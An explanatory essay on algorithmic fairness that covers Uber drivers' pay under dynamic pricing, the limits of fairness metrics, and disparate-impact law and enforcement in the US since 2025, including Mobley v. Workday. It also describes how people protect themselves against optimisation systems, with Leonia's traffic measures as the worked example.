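The best evidence on Uber drivers' pay comes from Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who used data protection law to get their records from the company. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

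| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving passengers | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel. The last row leaves out Uber's running costs, and its "before" figure covers January 2020 to February 2022.

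Uber's average percentage share per trip stayed the same while the amount it kept rose by 38%, because it took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. For two trips with fares of £10 and £40, a flat 25% share would give Uber £12.50. If it took 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its average share would still be 25%, but it would keep £17.

Pay also became harder to predict. A model trained on 2022 trips was worse at predicting 2023 pay than guessing the average. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips worked well again, so drivers may eventually be able to relearn which jobs are worth taking.

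Among 114 drivers with records throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked, though those who earned more tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered. A comparison by sex would have revealed little, because only 4% of the sample were women. Binns and colleagues worked with drivers to choose their measures instead of using standard fairness metrics.

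The study cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers volunteered, so they may have had more complaints than most of the roughly 100,000 in Britain. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It had earlier said its share had been stable for many years, and the average in the table supports this.

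American estimates vary more. NELP (2025), an advocacy group for workers, cites a Columbia Business School study which found that Uber's share rose from about 32% when it introduced upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024. A later Columbia analysis of only three drivers found that Uber kept more than half the fare on some rides, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Uber, replying to a separate report by the magazine Consumer Reports, says its American share is around 20% after insurance costs and has been for years.

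Much of this disagreement could come from how Uber's share is defined. If a passenger pays $20, the driver gets $12 and insurance costs $4, Uber's share is 40% before insurance and 20% after it. Either way, a metric that compared pay between groups of drivers would not detect a fall in every driver's share.

### When the aim is harmful

Fairness metrics and the formula can both miss the harm done by a system with a harmful aim. Suppose the benefit to the public of a face-recognition surveillance system is −15 if it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people and −10 if it works equally well on everyone. If the provider picks the fairer version, it has chosen the best available setting, so ΔB is zero, but the public is still worse off by 10. Kulynych and colleagues count this harm as an externality, but their formula includes it only if the provider's options include not building the system.

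Lending gives a subtler case, which Kulynych and colleagues call "predatory inclusion". The invented lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 0.5 on each default, so low scorers cost it 0.2 each on average. If it doubled their charges and gained 2 on each loan they repaid, it would break even on them (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0) and could approve all 200 applicants. Approval rates would be 100% in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. But 64 of the 80 low scorers in group B would default, and the other 16 would pay twice as much as the high scorers. (This assumes that the higher charges don't cause even more defaults.)

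*A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, illustrates the general point that fairness metrics can leave out serious harms. The paper analyses and improves an algorithmic system for turning elderly people into nutritious slurry.

### Loss of voice and credibility

Some harms are hard to count. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. A listener might believe a woman less than she deserves because of prejudice, or a person might lack the concepts to make sense of their own mistreatment. A platform can wrong many people in similar ways when it ranks posts, removes comments or scores users for reliability.

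Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to measure such harms. They define a deficit as

Δ = |I\* − I|,

where I\* is what a person should have, such as credibility that matches their reliability, and I is what they actually have. They then apply measures that economists developed for unequal incomes, such as the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

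They illustrate the need for this with a professional network that promotes the same share of good posts by men and by women. The network meets equal opportunity in every round, but promotion brings attention, which affects later rankings. Suppose each sex has ten equally good authors and the platform promotes five of each every week, which meets equal opportunity whichever five it picks. If it alternates between two sets of five, everyone has five promotions after ten weeks, and the Gini index of promotions is 0. If it always promotes the same five men and five women, half the authors have ten promotions and the rest have none, and the index is 0.5.

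Quaresmini and colleagues also simulated a network of 100 people in two equal groups. Repeatedly boosting one group's influence separated the groups more sharply in how much attention they received, while boosting random people made attention more unequal overall. But boosting one group also brought the two groups' opinions closer together, so a single index could be misleading.

Inequality measures such as the Gini index miss harm that falls equally on everyone, as group metrics do. If a platform halved the attention each person received, the index would not change. The deficit would rise, but calculating it requires someone to decide how much attention or credibility each person deserves. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that a poor proxy could hide the harm it was meant to measure. They also accept that disbelieving someone out of prejudice is wrong in itself, whatever the overall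 distribution of credibility.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further and question a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about them based on the prediction. They identified 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages. They then examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS, and found seven recurring flaws.

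| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Setting higher bail for risky defendants may itself make reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from the goal | The 2019 health-care algorithm predicted cost instead of illness |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
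| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did much worse in an outside study than its maker claimed |
| The system works less well for some groups | Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after critics alleged racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot contest decisions | Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefits fraud had no recourse |
| People respond to the rule | A proposed kidney transplant score gave patients less reason to look after their kidneys |

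Fairness metrics deal mainly with unequal performance between groups. A provider could eliminate that flaw and still have the other six.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can show how the system avoids these flaws. In the version published in 2024, they put the point slightly differently, arguing that the flaws prevent predictive optimisation from delivering the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. A proper appeals process, for instance, uses up much of the staff time the system was supposed to save.

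Eight prominent cases can't show how common the flaws are elsewhere, and for some entries the evidence is only partial. Several flaws also affect human judgement: Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and a judge who sets bail without an algorithm may still cause the reoffending she fears. The argument is a strong reason to make developers justify their systems, but a weaker reason to prefer the existing process, which may need just as much justification.

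### Acting on causes

Weerts objects to the fairness measures and also to the way software enforces them. Software that maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint makes the same kind of adjustment whether a gap in error rates arises because the model has too little data on one group, because past decisions were prejudiced, or because the groups' circumstances really differ. As Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality.

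She instead proposes finding the cause and choosing a remedy that fits it. If the model lacks information about a group, the organisation can collect more. If the model's labels come only from people whom staff already suspected, the organisation can investigate a random sample. If the groups' circumstances differ, it may be able to help people before the algorithm selects them. One of the Dutch data professionals she interviewed gave the example of people who face more checks because they supplied the wrong information or didn't know they owed a payment. Telling them what they need to do could prevent the problem.

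Suppose an agency checks 100 of every 1,000 people in group A and 200 of every 1,000 in group B, and a confusing form causes half the checks in B. A fairness constraint could equalise the rates at 150 each, which leaves the total unchanged and gives 50 more people in A an unnecessary check. A clearer form could instead reduce B's rate to 100, the same as A's.

None of the 14 professionals Weerts interviewed used the standard methods for removing bias from models, and several were reluctant to. They all worked in the Dutch public or semi-public sector, so companies may behave differently. Acting on causes is harder when the cause is poverty or discrimination by employers. A benefits agency can't remove either by redesigning a form, and it may still have to decide what to do with this year's applications.

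### How defenders of metrics can reply

One reply is that nobody designed fairness metrics to measure everything. A test for racial gaps in approvals is useful even if it doesn't measure effects on traffic or wages, and Kulynych and colleagues themselves credit fairness research with valuable breakthroughs. That usefulness does not excuse organisations that use a narrow result to call a whole system fair. Wang and colleagues found the hiring company HireVue advertising its product as "Fast. Fair. Flexible."

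Another reply is to add the missing harms to the objective. This can work well when someone can measure the harm, as with traffic or pay, and even a rough estimate helps. In the navigation example with a true cost of 4, a provider that assumed a cost of 2 would send 500 cars instead of 600, and the shortfall would fall from 4 to 1. Counting half the cost removes three quarters of the shortfall because the shortfall grows faster than the omitted cost.

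A total can hide who bears the losses. If 1,000 drivers each save three minutes and 50 residents each lose 40 minutes of sleep, the total is a net gain of 1,000 minutes. A planner could give the residents' losses more weight, but someone would have to choose the weight. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that any function can capture all human needs or the power one side has over the other. They also admit that their own model relies on the kind of calculation they criticise. A better objective also doesn't help if the provider has no reason to adopt it.

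The most practical defence of narrow fairness metrics is that courts can enforce them. Meta's settlement set numerical targets for its housing adverts, which an outside reviewer could check. A judge could hardly order a company to maximise the benefit to society. This is a good reason to keep tests simple, but a simple test doesn't have to compare groups. A minimum wage, for example, sets a level that every worker's pay must reach, so it can prevent harm that affects all groups equally.

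The result of such a test still depends on what it counts. British courts have ruled that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for a trip, while Uber pays them only for collecting and carrying passengers. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers in Binns and colleagues' study earned an average of £15.98 an hour by the courts' definition of working time and £29.46 by Uber's. An inspector can apply either definition to a driver's records, but a minimum standard for being believed would be much harder to write.

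## What happens when a provider will not act on its own?

A minimum standard helps people only if the provider has a reason to meet it, and fairness often costs money. When a default costs the invented lender 2, demographic parity cuts its profit from 28 to 16. Suppose a regulator catches one in ten lenders that ignore the rule. A lender that cares only about profit will then comply only if the penalty is above 120, ten times the 12 it saves by ignoring the rule. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 in its settlement over housing adverts, so the duty to build a new system probably mattered more to the company than the money.

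A provider can also choose a metric that it already passes. The lender's scores are calibrated and its approvals meet predictive parity, so it could truthfully publish both results without changing any decisions. Northpointe similarly defended COMPAS by citing predictive parity. There are good arguments for both criteria, so choosing them doesn't prove bad faith. But the choice is weaker evidence if the provider saw the results first.

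A provider has the least incentive to act when the people harmed are not its customers. If Waze sent drivers on slower routes to spare the town of Leonia, some might switch to another app, while the town's residents had no similar way to put pressure on the company.

Profit and fairness do not always conflict. LinkedIn introduced its fairness re-ranking worldwide after an experiment found no significant change in recruiters' messages. Outside pressure matters most when making a system fairer would make it noticeably less profitable. That pressure can come from the law or from the people the system affects.

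### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group disproportionately. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. The US Supreme Court adopted the idea of disparate impact for employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The court held that the employer could be liable even if it had not meant to discriminate.

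In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests that include the four-fifths rule. A selection rate less than 0.8 times the highest group's generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, so the lender's ratio of 0.4 falls well short. (The guidelines cover jobs rather than loans, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 40 people in B or by approving only 25 in A. If a default costs it 2, it loses less by refusing 25 high scorers in A, which cuts its profit from 28 to 18. If a default costs 0.5, it loses less by approving 20 low scorers in B, which cuts its profit from 49 to 45. In both cases the four-fifths rule costs the lender less than full demographic parity, but it can lead to the same levelling down.

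The result also depends on which outcome the employer counts. Suppose a background check passes 98% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of pass rates is 0.92, above 0.8. But the check rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to fail. With few applicants, one decision can change the result. An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

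### How a court's test differs from a fairness metric

A low ratio only starts the argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, has a test with three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
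2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

If the lender faced a similar test, its ratio of 0.4 would count against it at the first step. At the second step, the lender would reply that its scores predict repayment accurately. An applicant would then need to propose an alternative that served the lender just as well. Refusing 25 reliable-looking people in A would not qualify, because it would cost the lender 10. A better application form might qualify if it identified some of the 16 people in B who have the low score but would repay.

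A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would still have a ratio of 0.64 (32% against 50%), but it would have a strong defence at the second step. The legal test therefore permits gaps that demographic parity forbids. None of its steps requires equal error rates or calibrated scores, although either side could use such figures as evidence. The test also applies to one practice at a time, whereas a fairness metric can measure the combined result of everything a system does.

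### When the correction may be unlawful

Setting a separate cut-off for each group often meets a fairness criterion with the least loss of performance. American employers generally can't do this, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lender with a separate cut-off for each race would probably also break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on disparate treatment.

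Less direct corrections are legally riskier. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a lawsuit.

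The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the American government, takes the broader view that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, an employer might break the law by reweighting its training data to narrow a racial gap, or by choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models, even if the finished model never used race as an input. But the court in *Ricci* also said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A developer who compares models before using any of them therefore seems legally safer than one who changes the results after seeing who passed.

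### American enforcement since 2025

Federal pressure on providers has weakened. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and it gave those that police lending and housing 45 days to review their pending cases. It also required agencies to re-examine existing court settlements and the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

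On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, they pressure employers to make decisions by race, and disparate impact should lead to liability only where it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. Under the limits it proposed, an employer would have to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to show that this practice, rather than an outside factor, caused the gap, and give specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. The Justice Department added that businesses could use aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without fear of violating Title VII merely because results differ between groups.

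The opinion has less legal force than this suggests. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, explains that the opinion does not change Title VII and individuals can still sue. Lawyers and economists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* said the opinion could not protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. A group of former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, called it "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

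The DOJ's shift may still change what employers do. In *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, the law firm Reed Smith expects some employers to be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations and on studies of whether their tests predict job performance. An economist quoted by Bloomberg Government advises against this, because a company that faces a lawsuit needs data to defend itself. The same data could help the plaintiff, so a company that expects few lawsuits might prefer not to collect it.

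The US government may soon collect less demographic data too. Since 1966, the EEOC has required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the agency voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Critics replied that the agency would lose an important way to find discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring.

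Several states have moved in the opposite direction. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states argue that disparate-impact liability remains constitutional and enforceable, and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. California's attorney general announced guidance on 16 September 2026 (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*). A company that hires across the country may therefore face little risk from federal agencies but substantial risk from states and rejected applicants.

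### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case concerns Workday, which sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says he applied for over 100 jobs through its software and got none. He alleges that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability, and the case now includes a claim of sex discrimination. One tool compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

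Workday doesn't employ the people its software screens, so the court first had to decide whether applicants could sue it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the court allowed them to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Their claims can cover what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

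Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. On 10 November, Workday asked her to break up the age group and to reject the applicants' request to bring nationwide class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that two different companies built the tools, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. The court will hear the request for class actions on 9 March 2027. It has not decided whether any of the tools discriminates.

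The dispute over grouping the applicants matters because combined figures can mislead. Suppose one employer passes half of all its applicants and another passes a tenth, and neither treats older people differently. If 80 of 100 younger people apply to the first employer and 80 of 100 older people apply to the second, with the rest of each group applying to the other employer, 42% of the younger people pass and only 18% of the older ones. The ratio of the older group's pass rate to the younger group's is then 0.43, although it is 1 at each employer. Separate figures can also hide a real bias, because a small bias in a shared tool may be invisible at any one employer and clear across thousands.

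Better data could distinguish these cases, but the applicants may struggle to get it. The court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant records, because the records belong to the employers.

### Laws that require checks

A lawsuit comes after the harm, so some governments require providers to look for bias beforehand. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the ratios used in the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

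Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so one with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

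Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Both investigations measured whether employers complied, so neither shows how biased the tools are.

Broader laws have been slow to take effect. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in 2025 the legislature postponed its effective date.

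The European Union's AI Act classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as seen in predictive policing. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric, so a provider can still favour one that suits it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

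### Protective optimisation technologies

None of these laws would have helped Leonia much, because its residents were not a protected group and had no decision to appeal. Kulynych and colleagues propose that people in this position act on the system from outside, using what they call protective optimisation technologies, or POTs. Since an optimisation system responds to its inputs, the people it harms can change those inputs, without the provider's agreement or knowledge, so that the provider's best choice harms them less.

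People were already doing this before the idea had a name. Uber drivers have switched off the app together to create a shortage and push up fares. Pokémon Go players have edited the public map the game uses so that more in-game resources appear near them. The AdNauseam software clicks on every advert its user sees to flood the advertising network with false information, though it achieves little unless a great many people use it.

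In mathematical terms, the people affected have to predict how the provider will respond. Let x be the system's inputs if they do nothing and x′ the inputs after they act. They try to

minimise C(x → x′) and maximise B(θ′), where θ′ = the θ that maximises U(x′; θ).

C is the cost of changing the inputs, U is the provider's utility, and θ′ is the setting the provider will choose once it sees the new inputs. B is the benefit to the people acting, who know it better than the provider does because it is their own.

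### Keeping through traffic out of Leonia

Kulynych and colleagues worked this out in detail using their model of Leonia's streets. The town can't stop the app from choosing the fastest route, but it can make its streets slower, for example with speed bumps, stop signs or lower speed limits.

A computer chooses which of the town's 661 road segments to slow so that every route through the town takes at least as long as the highway. Of the plans that achieve this, it picks the one that alters the shortest total length of road, since changes to long roads are likely to disturb residents more.

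It matters which streets a town slows. Suppose the highway takes five minutes, and two routes through the town take 4 and 4.5 minutes. If the town slows only the faster route, the app switches to the other. But if both routes begin on the same two-minute street, making that street take 50% longer adds a minute to each route. The routes then take 5 and 5.5 minutes, and drivers have no reason to leave the highway.

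The results for Leonia depend on how much the town can slow any one segment.

| Largest increase in a segment's travel time | Highway speed at which the app starts using Leonia |
|---|---|
| No change | 31 mph |
| 25% | 26 mph |
| 75% | 19 mph |

With the largest changes, the town stays free of through traffic unless the highway is very congested. In Lieusaint, the French town in the same study, these changes lower the critical speed from 16 mph to about 10 mph. No plan works once the highway comes to a standstill, because any street with moving traffic is then faster.

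This protection also slows residents down, since they drive on the same streets. Kulynych and colleagues measured the increase in the average journey time between any two points in town. The increase is larger for plans that still work when highway traffic is slower, and it was larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia. This average doesn't account for who makes the journeys, and an extra minute may be much worse for someone waiting for an ambulance than for a commuter.

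Leonia itself tried something simpler and closed its streets to non-local traffic for a while, but this turned out to be illegal.

### Gaming, arms races and shifted harm

Some of the drivers kept out of Leonia would stay on the highway, but the app might send others through the next town. If that town then slowed its own streets, the app would look for a route through a third. Each town would have acted reasonably, yet residents of all of them would have slower journeys, and the through traffic would end up wherever people were least able to respond. A regional plan could avoid this, but it would require towns to cooperate, which a POT does not.

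Harm can also shift to the provider or its other users. In a credit simulation, Kulynych and colleagues found that volunteers could reduce wrongful refusals for poorer applicants by taking out and repaying carefully chosen loans. However, the bank then approved more people who would default.

Providers may call all this gaming. Kulynych and colleagues reply that POTs are meant for people who are badly placed to cope with a system's effects and have no other way to contest them. This is a reasonable defence of Leonia, whose speed bumps deceive nobody. It is weaker when a POT feeds a system false information, for example by simulating phones to make an empty street look congested. This misleads drivers who rely on the app and have done nothing wrong, and other people can use the same trick for worse reasons.

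Job applications show how an arms race can start. Jobscan, a commercial tool, helps applicants edit their CVs to get past automated screening. Suppose 100 people apply for ten interviews. If 20 of them use such a tool, they may take places from better candidates who don't. If all 100 use it, there are still only ten interviews, and the employer's scores become less informative. The employer may then turn to signals that are harder to change, such as the university someone attended. That could hurt the applicants the tool was meant to help.

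Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that in such a contest, people with the most knowledge and resources are likely to have the most effective tools. A rich suburb, for example, can hire traffic engineers sooner than a poor one. They argue that designers should therefore build POTs for people with less power, but anyone can use a published method. They also admit that POTs may be impossible to build against systems that track people through many channels at once. A loan applicant, for example, can't easily change years of records held by several companies.
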